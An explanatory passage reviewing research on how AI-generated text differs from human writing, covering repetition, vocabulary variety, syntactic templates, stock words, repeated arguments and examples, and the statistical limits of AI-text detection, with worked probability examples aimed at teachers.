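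Cleaner training data may well have helped reduce repetition, since web pages are full of repeated menus and notices. Testing this properly would mean training the same model twice, with and without those pages. Chat training is another plausible cause, because people who rate a chatbot's answers would presumably mark down repetitive ones.

Chat training may also have made models' writing less varied in other ways. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares news text by journalists with text from two generations of models. The older models, trained before 2023, had only learned to continue text. The newer ones, trained up to 2024, included chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The newer models used less varied grammar and much less varied vocabulary than the older ones, and their text was less varied than the journalists' in both respects. The two generations differ in more than chat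 training, so the comparison is at best suggestive evidence that chat training reduced variety. It does show that a model can stop looping without becoming more varied.

### Exact words and phrases

The simplest measure of repetition is how often a text reuses the same words. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) compared Hindi text by people and by several language models, and found that most of the models reused words slightly more often than the people did.

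Even that small difference may come partly from length, because anyone who keeps writing on one subject has to reuse words. Most of the models used more different words than the people did but had a lower type-token ratio (different words divided by total words), so the machine text must have contained more words overall. If a person writes 200 words, 120 of them different, and a model writes 400 words, 200 of them different, the person's ratio is 0.6 and the model's is 0.5.

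The difference is clearer in large collections of text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) counted the different words in a collection as it grew, and the count rose much faster for human text than for text from any of the models. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people also use a wider range of phrases. Any given three words tend to have more different fourth words after them in a collection of human text than in one of machine text.

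These results are about repetition across many texts. A model could use 200 different words in each essay, but mostly the same 200 every time. Its vocabulary would look rich in any one essay, and a reader would have to compare many essays to notice how narrow it is.

### Variety of vocabulary

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, so researchers often prefer the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD). A program recalculates the ratio after every word. When the ratio drops below 0.72, the program ends that stretch of text and starts again from the next word. The score is roughly the average length of a stretch, so a higher score means a more varied vocabulary.

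Here is the calculation for "She poured the tea and she drank the tea".

| Latest word | Words so far | Different words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| she | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| drank | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |
| the | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| tea | 9 | 6 | 0.67 |

The stretch ends at the ninth word. Ordinary prose, which has more to talk about than tea, can go on for much longer.

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tried to use this measure to rank 18 recent models by how stiff and repetitive their writing was. The researchers, from a startup called Slashy, sampled each model up to ten times on each of 112 writing tasks, including emails, essays, social media posts and workplace chat messages. They compared the resulting 19,928 texts with human writing from before ChatGPT. They expected poor machine prose to have a less varied vocabulary, but every model scored higher for variety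 than the human texts in all four kinds of writing, so they dropped the measure from their ranking.

The result is consistent, but the comparison isn't very fair. The human texts were blog posts, tweets, emails from the energy company Enron and messages from the chat service Discord, none of them written in answer to the 112 tasks. Going by the published totals, the tweets and chat messages average only about 14 words each, which leaves very little to measure. The emails and blog posts are longer, at about 120 and 370 words, but people probably took less care over many of them than a student would over an essay.

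Most earlier studies found that machine text had a less varied vocabulary than human text. Terčon and Dobrovoljc's review cites seven studies that found this and only two that found the reverse. Five of the seven date from 2023, so they tested early chatbots or older models. One of them seems to be *ArguGPT*, whose results depended on which students it compared the model with.

| Study | Machine text | Human text | More varied vocabulary |
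|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Essays by gpt-3.5-turbo | Essays by middling learners | Machine |
| Liu and colleagues | Essays by gpt-3.5-turbo | Essays by advanced learners | Human |
| *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* | News text by chat models up to 2024 | Professional news | Human |
| Roongta and colleagues | Four kinds of text by 18 recent models | Emails, blogs, tweets and chat | Machine |

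The models use a more varied vocabulary than casual or less fluent writers, but a less varied one than professionals and advanced learners. So among many students, a small vocabulary may already suggest a human writer rather than AI, but the evidence doesn't show that this is true of people in general. A teacher who takes a small vocabulary as a sign of AI is probably more likely to wrongly accuse a struggling student than to identify AI-generated text.

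*The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) found a similar pattern in essays that learners of English wrote with the help of older or newer models. Those who used newer models had higher MTLD scores, especially if they were in the top third of the class. The paper suggests that weaker students gained less because they rely more heavily on a model, whichever one they use. This explanation is a little odd, since the choice of model should matter most to those who rely on it most. Perhaps stronger students were better at asking for varied wording.

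Text with a varied vocabulary can still be easy to predict. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* measured perplexity with two Llama models of different sizes. The median was 7.0 and 5.4 for human text, but only 2.6 and 2.1 for text by other models. The machine responses were also much longer than the human ones, which may account for some of the gap. Detectors that rely on predictability can therefore still find a difference when the obvious repetition is gone.

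### Sentence patterns

Two sentences can follow the same grammatical pattern with hardly a word in common. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". Both phrases have the order article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

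To find such patterns, the researchers used a program to label every word in a collection of texts with its part of speech. They called the sequences of labels that recurred most often "templates". They looked for six-word templates in summaries by nine models, including GPT-4o, and in summaries by people. The summaries covered film reviews, news articles and medical research.

About 95% of the models' film summaries contained at least one template, compared with 46% of the human-written summaries. The average for all human texts was lower, at 38%, but it includes the reviews the summaries were based on (29%), so the summaries alone are the fairer comparison.

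Length matters here too, because a longer text has more chances to include a template. A template appeared in 98% of the human news articles but only 36% of the much shorter human summaries. The table compares GPT-4o's summaries with human ones, with and without an adjustment for length.

| Subject | Human summaries with a template | GPT-4o summaries with a template | Templates per 1,000 words, human | Templates per 1,000 words, GPT-4o |
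|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 98% | 40 | 41 |
| News | 36% | 91% | 13 | 26 |
| Medical research | 83% | 96% | 49 | 11 |

Per word, GPT-4o used templates about twice as often as people did in news summaries, about as often in film summaries, and much less often in medical ones. People who summarize medical research follow strict conventions, so their writing is formulaic too. The other eight models used more templates per word than people did in film and news summaries, but only two of them did in medical summaries.

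Shaib and colleagues also compressed the sequences of labels with gzip, a program that shortens repeated strings and so shrinks repetitive text more. The labels for GPT-4o's medical summaries shrank by a factor of 6.1, compared with 5.6 for the human summaries, even though GPT-4o's summaries contained fewer templates per word. So whether GPT-4o was more formulaic than the medical writers depends on the measure.

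Changing the decoding settings, which had greatly reduced loops, made almost no difference to templates. Shaib and colleagues tried ten combinations of settings with the language model OLMo, and with each one, between 96% and 98% of its film summaries contained a template. Larger models weren't less formulaic either. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the largest used the most templates per word in film summaries.

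The training data explains these patterns better than the settings do. Shaib and colleagues found about 75% of OLMo's templates among the most common sequences in a sample of its training text, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. OLMo assigned templates a higher probability than other sequences at its first saved checkpoint, long before its chat training, and chat training didn't remove them. Changing the training data is the obvious way to try to remove the templates, but the researchers didn't retrain the model on different data, so they haven't shown that this would work.

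In this study, a template is a pattern that recurs across a collection of texts. It may appear only once in any one text, so a teacher could notice that an essay sounds familiar without finding any repetition in it. Each model also counts as a single writer, while the human summaries presumably had several authors with different habits. Shaib and colleagues don't claim that templates can be used to detect AI.

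### Stock phrases and favorite words

Some words and phrases recur noticeably often in machine text. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) reports that the word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of models' responses to creative writing tasks. Phrases such as "weight of", "sense of" and "mix of" were also frequent in the responses, but rare or absent in the human paragraphs used for comparison.

Such habits can fade. Roongta and colleagues counted how often a set of stock constructions appeared in their texts from recent models. In all four kinds of writing, the median score showed no overuse of "delve", "tapestry" or "hope this email finds you" compared with human writing. Formal greetings were not allowed in some tasks, which may have reduced use of the last phrase but doesn't explain the result for the other two.

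Models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes, the long dashes that many people now associate with ChatGPT, per 1,000 words, while even the human collection with the most had only 0.04. Part of that gap may reflect old software and typing habits, and a novelist or journalist might use plenty of dashes. Overall, the typical model either didn't overuse a construction or used it at least three times as often as people did, with very little in between.

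A word can become less common in scientific abstracts after it becomes known as a sign of AI writing. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in about 1.3 million abstracts from 2018 to 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. "Delve" and "intricate" became more common after ChatGPT's release, then began to decline around April 2024, just after researchers had publicly linked such words to ChatGPT. "Significant" and "additionally" kept rising, while "is" and "are" kept declining.

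Geng and Trotta think that authors kept using ChatGPT but removed the words that might give them away. The decline in those words began too early for its main cause to be the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which other researchers had credited. Fewer people had heard that "significant" was also a sign of ChatGPT. The paper that pointed it out had 11 citations by January 2025, compared with 87 and 58 for the two papers that made the other words famous. "Significant" is also so ordinary that authors may not think it worth removing.

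Authors can also ask the model to avoid such words. When Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o mini revise abstracts, it added words such as "pivotal" and "intricate". When told not to use four such words, it used them less often but didn't drop them entirely. Nobody knows which published abstracts a model had revised, so we can't tell from them how much each method contributed.

Neither the famous AI words nor the ordinary ones help much in judging a single essay. A student who wants to hide AI use can look up the famous words and delete them, while an honest student may use "delve" without knowing it is suspicious. Ordinary words are more likely to be left in because they don't stand out, but they are weak evidence. Suppose 20% of human essays and 40% of AI essays contain "significant". Finding the word only doubles the odds that an essay is AI-generated, which is far from enough for an accusation.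 Across thousands of essays, though, a rise from 20% to 25% in the share containing the word could show quite clearly that something had changed.

### Restated ideas

No published study appears to have repeated Dou and colleagues' annotation on a model from 2023 or later. This is a serious gap, because restating an idea was how GPT-3 most often seemed to repeat itself. Counting words can't fill it. Consider these three sentences:

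*Public transport cuts pollution. Buses and trains keep the air clean. Fewer cars would mean healthier streets.*

All 17 words are different, so the type-token ratio is 1, the maximum. A reader might still complain that the writer has made the same point three times. If newer models vary their words more, this kind of repetition may also have become harder to detect.

*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* provides the closest recent evidence, from a comparison of research introductions. It measured how often an introduction returned to a stage of the argument it had already left, such as going back to the background after pointing out a gap in earlier work. Of the human introductions, 66% did this at least once. With an ordinary prompt, the figures were 70% for GPT-5.5, 74% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 67% for Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. None of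 these differed significantly from the human rate. Only Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was much higher, at 95%.

So at least three of the four models don't return to earlier stages of an argument more than researchers do. But returning to a stage is different from restating an idea. An author may go back to the background to discuss a new paper, and a model may make the same point twice within one stage.

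Other evidence conflicts on whether models pad their writing. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* argues that a person would fit more ideas than a model into the same number of words. It bases this on the variety of words and phrases, which is a poor measure of ideas, as the three sentences about transport show. Desai and colleagues cite research that found nearly the opposite in recent models from several labs. These models write in a dense style that saves tokens but is harder for people to read. A dense sentence can still repeat the one before it, so this research doesn't settle the question either.

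A useful new test would compare whole student essays with a chatbot's answers to the same questions, generated with the chatbot's usual settings. Each essay would need several readers, since each of Dou and colleagues' workers missed about two thirds of the repetition that the others marked. The researchers would also have to decide whether a conclusion that restates the thesis counts as repetition, because teachers often tell students to write one.

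### The clues that current models cite

Models used as detectors can list their evidence, so readers can check whether it includes repetition. Desai and colleagues examined explanations by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol for 2,432 documents. They used GPT-6.1 Sol to sort the clues in them into 119 types about wording and 132 about ideas. Their appendix gives six examples.

| What the clue concerns | Clue | Points to |
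|---|---|---|
| Wording | Hedging and diplomatic softening | AI |
| Ideas | Themes and morals spelled out | AI |
| Ideas | Criticism and advice that could apply to anything | AI |
| Ideas | Precise facts and technical detail | Human |
| Ideas | Solutions tailored to the problem | Human |
| Ideas | Revelations that change how earlier events look | Human |

None of the six examples is repetition. The closest is a moral spelled out at the end of a story, since it tells readers what the events have already shown. But Desai and colleagues chose these examples because they matched the findings of three earlier studies, two for each study, so they don't show how often the models cited repetition, or whether it was among the other 245 types.

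Models do cite repetition as a clue when they have to name the lab whose model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 often noted that stories by Claude models repeat motifs and call back to their openings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon noted that these stories repeat a word for emphasis, and both models mentioned clauses strung together with "and". The published list includes only clues that appeared in explanations for at least a quarter of a lab's texts in a given kind of writing, and clearly more often than for any other lab's.

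A motif that returns at the end of a story is a different kind of repetition from the kind Dou and colleagues found in GPT-3. Many human authors use this literary device too, so although it may help to distinguish Claude from GPT, it may not help much to distinguish Claude from a person.

Citing a clue also doesn't prove that it affected the verdict, as Desai and colleagues' test with altered dates showed. Researchers could test repetition in a similar way by removing the repeated passages from a set of essays, running the detector again, and counting how many verdicts change.

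## Do models keep giving the same examples?

Examples can be repetitive within one essay or across many. An essay on city traffic that praises the bicycle lanes of Copenhagen, Amsterdam and Utrecht gives three similar examples, which any reader can see. If 12 students in a class of 30 write about Copenhagen, each essay may be varied and well argued, and only someone who reads the whole set will notice the repetition. The instructors in *ArguGPT* seem to have been complaining about similar examples within one essay. The same example in many essays could be better evidence of AI, since students who ask a few chatbots the same question may get much the same answer.

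Some experienced readers say they have noticed models repeating examples. Will Geiger had read about 10,000 college application essays before ChatGPT came out. Soon after its release, according to The Hechinger Report, Geiger began to see certain examples and words repeatedly in essays by different students. This is one person's impression, and to test it researchers have to decide what counts as the same example.

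### Three ways to measure similarity

Consider three sentences from three invented essays:

- A: *Copenhagen's bicycle lanes show that cities can reduce traffic.*
- B: *Danish commuters gave up driving once cycling in the capital felt safe.*
- C: *Copenhagen's bicycle lanes show that cities can waste money.*

The simplest measure counts shared phrases. It detects the overlap between A and C, which have the same first seven words, but not the similarity between A and B, which make nearly the same point without sharing any words.

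Another measure compares meanings. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two lists, it usually calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers / (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

The length of a list here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the similarity is 0. A, B and C would probably have fairly similar embeddings because all three are about cycling in the same city, even though C disagrees with the others.

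Individual scores are also hard to interpret. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) used embeddings to find repeated arguments in debates between models. The scores agreed only weakly with human judgments of individual arguments, although the highest-scoring arguments did contain more genuine repetition.

The third method is to extract the claims from each essay, or the plot events from each story, and have a person or a model judge which ones match. This would match A with B but not with C. But the result depends on how broadly the judge defines a claim, and the method would not detect that C uses the same example as A and B to argue the opposite. A study of repeated examples would have to match the examples themselves.

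### Different models, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models resemble each other. The researchers chose 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for a motto or a product description, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto word for word, and both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

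Two advertisements for the same phone case are bound to have a lot in common, which helps explain why those scores are higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so answering the same question may account for much of the similarity, but some remains to be explained.

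In the most famous example, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The figure was 90.2% in a set of older answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. These results are difficult to judge because many people would also think of a river, and neither study gave people the same requests. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

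In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open-weight models in 13 languages and found the models' text more uniform than people's. The size of the gap was related to how well a model handled the language, which they describe as a tradeoff between performance and diversity.

### Counting repeated arguments

*Argument Collapse* (2026) comes closest to directly counting repeated examples, though it counts repeated arguments in opinion essays. Kim, Chang and colleagues collected 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer ones from *Boston Review* forums. They gave the same questions to five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then extracted each essay's main argument and supporting points and judged which of them substantially overlapped. On 100 sampled pairs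 of main arguments, it agreed with each of two human judges 93% of the time.

An argument counted as unique if no other essay in its group made substantially the same one. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated how often arguments would count as unique in samples of equal size. For example, if three of the other nine essays in a group of ten share an essay's argument, the chance that it counts as unique in a random sample of five that includes that essay is 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or about 12%.

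| Share that was unique | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting points, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting points, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

The figures for supporting points come from essays with the same main argument, so they don't just reflect models choosing the same side. An argument with even one match doesn't count as unique, so the 3.4% figure doesn't mean that all five models always agreed.

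Sometimes the models did give the same answer, though. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five typically said that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop trying to make everything sterile. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious purification or about accepting that life is messy.

The human writers were invited contributors, and the editors presumably wanted a range of opinions. Students who have had the same lessons would probably agree more often, so the gap in a classroom may be smaller. The models may also have been trained on some of the older debates. In six recent *Boston Review* forums, where this was less likely, the gap was still large (84.0% against 35.6%).

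To support their claims, the models often used the same general principles or phrases such as "research indicates", rather than the same examples. People more often named a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) similarly reports that people drew more on personal experience and models more on statistics and logic. A teacher who looks only for recurring examples could therefore miss a stack of essays that all make the same general points.

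Asking a model for variety reduces repetition, but only partly. When Kim and colleagues asked for several different essays in one request, the share of unique main arguments ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, which was above the human rate. Each model still covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people made. Students who each ask for one essay in a separate chat miss most of this benefit, because the chatbot has no access to the essays it wrote for their classmates.

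A student who gives the chatbot a thesis may not get original support for it either. Kim and colleagues gave models the main argument, background and tone of different human writers. Among a model's essays with the same main argument, only 18.4% of the supporting points were unique on average.

### Admissions essays

College admissions essays might vary more, since applicants usually write about their own lives, but a chatbot has those details only if the applicant supplies them. *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025), a Cornell University study, compared 30,000 applicants' essays from before ChatGPT with essays by eight models. Software could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. Giving the models details of an applicant's identity did little to make their essays more like those of similar applicants. These results mostly concern language, so they don't show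 whether the models kept telling the same stories.

Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, used embeddings to compare the ideas in 1,600 human essays and 1,000 by GPT-5-mini. Their program grouped similar passages into clusters. An essay scored highly if its content lay far from the dense clusters or did not fit neatly into any one of them. The researchers drew 120 essays from each source, compared the average scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. The human average was higher by a median of 0.99, on a scale where each part of the score has a standard deviation of 1. Human essays also scored higher in all eight combinations of institution and essay question.

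*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 2,200 admissions essays that had a similar result. Each additional human essay contributed more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay, and changing the prompts and settings did not eliminate this difference.

A reader who sees only one essay may not notice this repetition. In Moon and colleagues' data, human essays with more unusual ideas also got higher creativity ratings from an automatic scorer (standardized slope 0.67), but the relationship was much weaker for AI essays (0.05). The researchers think models can use varied, creative-sounding language while repeating a narrow set of ideas.

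Unoriginal ideas are a risky reason to suspect someone of using AI, though. The human essays that most resembled GPT-5-mini's came from applicants with slightly lower SAT scores and college grades. The relationship was weak, but a teacher who treats commonplace ideas as a sign of AI would probably suspect lower-scoring students a little more often.

### What a familiar example proves

A familiar example can be strong evidence if models use it often and students rarely do. All the numbers in this calculation are invented. A chatbot mentions Copenhagen in 40% of its essays on city traffic, and students who write unaided mention it in 2% of theirs. The teacher starts with a 10% suspicion that any given essay is AI-generated. Out of 1,000 essays, that means:

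| | AI-generated | Student-written |
|---|---|---|
| All essays | 100 | 900 |
| Essays that mention Copenhagen | 40 | 18 |

Of the 58 essays that mention Copenhagen, 40 (69%) are AI-generated. Using odds gives the same result. A 10% suspicion that an essay is AI-generated means odds of 1 to 9. AI essays are 20 times as likely to mention Copenhagen (40% versus 2%), so finding it raises the odds to 20 to 9, which is a probability of 20/29, or 69%.

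The answer depends heavily on the starting suspicion. Isley and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of college applicants said they had used AI to help write their personal essays. A fifth of those, or 6% of all applicants, said it had produced a final draft. The Copenhagen example would raise a starting suspicion of 6% to 56%, and one of 50% to 95%.

It depends even more on how often honest students use the example. If the teacher discussed Copenhagen in class, far more than 2% of them might mention it. A shared textbook or the first result of a web search could have the same effect. Some students may also take ideas from a chatbot and then write the essay themselves.

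| Invented situation | AI essays with the example | Student-written essays with the example | Share that are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students rarely think of Copenhagen | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| After a lesson on Copenhagen, 30% of students mention it | 40 | 270 | 13% |
| A tenth of the student writers took their ideas from the chatbot | 40 | 52 | 43% |

In the last row, the example may correctly show where an idea came from, but not who wrote the essay. Writing assistants make the author even harder to identify. Roongta and colleagues cite an analysis of 880,000 texts which found that these tools weaken the features that distinguish one author from another. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* describes an experiment in which writing with a model made different people's texts more alike in content as well as vocabulary.

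A teacher could estimate the two rates by asking a chatbot the essay question 50 times and checking 50 old student essays. But if only one of the old essays mentions Copenhagen, the true rate among students could plausibly be as high as 10%. At that rate, the example would be only four times as common in AI essays as in student essays, and the teacher's suspicion would rise from 10% to 31%. The chatbot's rate would also change with the model and the wording of the request.

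Real arguments may be less distinctive than the invented example. In *Argument Collapse*, 77% of the models' main arguments in the *New York Times* debates overlapped with one that a human writer had made. All five models gave the moderate answer about cleanliness, but so did two of nine people. If those proportions held for whole essays, the argument would be 4.5 times as common in AI text as in human text, and finding it in an essay would raise the probability that AI wrote it from 10% to 33%.

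A teacher also cannot multiply the odds by 20 again for each additional familiar example, because a student who remembers Copenhagen from a lesson may well remember Amsterdam from the same lesson. A long list of suspicious examples also creates false alarms. If the list had 30 examples and each appeared independently in 2% of honest essays, about 45% of those essays would contain at least one.

### Alike in content, different in style

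Although models give such similar answers, Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They gave every model the same story prompts, news topics and op-ed briefs, so a text's subject could not reveal its source. The op-ed briefs came from MARGO, a collection of op-eds by five models in eight languages that Gill and colleagues published in 2026. Desai and colleagues list the MARGO research among recent evidence that AI writing is becoming more uniform.

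Three op-eds can make the same argument about Copenhagen and still differ in many small ways. Claude Opus 5.5 and other models cited these differences, among other habits, when they identified a lab correctly.

| Lab | Content and tone | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hedged claims, aphorisms | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item in a list |
| Anthropic | Dry wit, fair treatment of opposing views | Spaces around dashes |
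| Google | Stacked adjectives, clichés, invented sources | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

A story's content can also hint at who or what wrote it. For *StoryScope* (2026), Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues took 10,272 published short stories and had a model work out a writing prompt for each. Five other models then wrote stories from the prompts, averaging nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash recorded up to 304 features of every story, such as whether it used flashbacks and how its conflict ended.

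The models' stories were more like each other than like the human ones. About 79% of them had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human stories, and the narrator explained the theme in 77%, compared with 52%. The human version was the most unusual of the six 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. This may be partly because the human authors invented their own premises and had their work selected for publication, while the models worked from a summary of someone else's idea.

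Yet a program that saw only the plot and other narrative choices, not the style, identified which of six sources wrote a story 68.4% of the time. GPT, for instance, used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources. Finding gossip used this way in a story raises the odds that GPT wrote it by a factor of only about 1.3, but 20 independent clues of that strength would raise them by a factor of about 190. Real clues overlap, so the true gain would be smaller. A trained detector with access to the full text identified the source 99.8% of the time.

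So a group of models can be close together compared with people and still be distinguishable from each other. Editing the style of AI text doesn't necessarily hide that AI wrote it. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and other common faults. Their program's score for separating AI stories from human ones, based on narrative choices alone, fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

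A lab's style can also spread to its competitors. For texts from labs outside the three largest, the best model in Desai and colleagues' test named the right lab only 35% of the time. Three leading models attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5. Desai and colleagues think the likely reason is distillation, or training a model on another model's output. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing this with Claude.

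Desai and colleagues also got the 98% with a prompt that told the model an AI had written the text and asked which one. A teacher would first need to know whether an AI had written it. If a teacher used the same prompt on an honest student's essay, the model would probably name a lab and list reasons.

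## Must detection get harder as models improve?

Many people expect detection to fail eventually. Language models learn from human writing, so a better model should imitate it better, and if a model ever wrote exactly as people do, no detector could beat guessing. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) turned part of this argument into a theorem that limits how well any possible detector can do.

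### The limit on every detector

The theorem connects two quantities. The first is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. DetectGPT's 97% on news articles was an AUROC of 0.97.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For any set of possible texts, such as all essays that mention Copenhagen, each source has some probability of producing a text in that set. TV is the largest gap between the two probabilities across all possible sets. If the set with the largest gap contains 70% of machine texts and 20% of human ones, TV is 0.5.

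The texts that a detector flags are also a set, so its true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. For a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
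|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column matters more to a school. Even with an AUROC of 0.875, a school that accepts no more than 1% false positives would miss about half of the AI essays. To catch 90% of them, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that TV is small or that it shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues state that they assume it shrinks.

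### Small differences add up

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but argue that it leads to too much pessimism, because a detector can often look at more text. Suppose that 30% of machine sentences and 20% of human ones contain a list of three items. Finding such a list in one sentence raises the chance of AI authorship from 50% to only 60%.

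In 100 independent sentences, the expected counts are 30 lists from the machine and 20 from the person. These counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) for *n* sentences and a rate of *p*, which gives 4.6 for the machine and 4.0 for the person. The expected counts are therefore more than two standard deviations apart.

| Sentences | Flag the text if it has at least | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
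|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 list | 30% | 20% |
| 100 | 25 lists | 89% | 13% |
| 100 | 31 lists | 45% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 100 lists | 99% | 0.9% |

This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to whole texts. Two sources can have a total variation distance of 0.1 for single sentences and a much higher one for texts of 400 sentences.

Chakraborty and colleagues show that the amount of text needed for detection grows with 1/TV². If a new model halves the distance per sentence (TV), a detector needs about four times as many sentences, but essay assignments won't get longer to match. A 500-word essay has about 25 sentences, too few for this one feature to be much use. Real detectors combine many features, which helps in the same way as extra length.

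A teacher could also pool several essays from the same student. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier's score rose from 73% with one passage to 97% with two from the same source. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) recommends joining an author's social media posts for the same reason, even if they don't form a coherent text. But pooling works only if all the texts have the same origin. If a student used a chatbot for one essay in six, the five the student wrote would dilute the evidence.

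Real sentences aren't independent, either. An essay comparing three cities will probably list all three repeatedly, whoever writes it. Writers also differ in their habits. Suppose half the students put lists of three in 10% of their sentences and the other half in 30%. The average is still 20%, but the second half match the machine's rate, so this feature couldn't distinguish them from the machine however much text they wrote.

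Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem, which covers dependent sentences, shows that detection needs more text when sentences on the same topic resemble each other more closely, but still succeeds with enough text. The theorem assumes that a text divides into independent topics, but a writer's habits run through all of them. Chakraborty and colleagues also argue that human writing is too diverse for a model to match completely. That is probably true, but a student who happens to write like the model could still be wrongly flagged.

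### Do better models write more like people?

Sadasivan and colleagues tested their assumption in two small experiments. In the first, they trained simple networks on artificial three-token sequences, and the larger networks reproduced the sequences more faithfully. In the second, they estimated the total variation distance (TV) between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the order of the groups. The larger models' output was closer to the web text.

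Both experiments used models trained only to predict text, and improving such a model largely means making its output more like its training text. Chatbots receive further training to give answers that people like, which may differ from what people would write.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, call the difference the "Turing-test gap". Suppose people answer a question briefly 60% of the time, in moderate detail 30% of the time and at length 10% of the time. Readers like detail, so training doubles the weight of moderately detailed answers and quadruples that of long ones.

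| Answer | Share people write | Weight | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60% | 1 | 37.5% |
| Moderate | 30% | 2 | 37.5% |
| Long | 10% | 4 | 25% |

The total variation distance between the two is now 0.225, even though a person might have written any of the answers. In principle, training on human preferences could bring a model's writing closer to people's if those preferences happened to correct the existing differences. Yuan, Lin and colleagues found no consistent sign of this in three collections of human preferences.

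They also trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on answers that people had written and voted on. The more weight they gave to popular answers, the lower the probability the models assigned to other human answers. The same happened when they favored unpopular answers or set the weights at random. So favoring any answers over others, regardless of voters' tastes, moved the models away from the full range of human writing.

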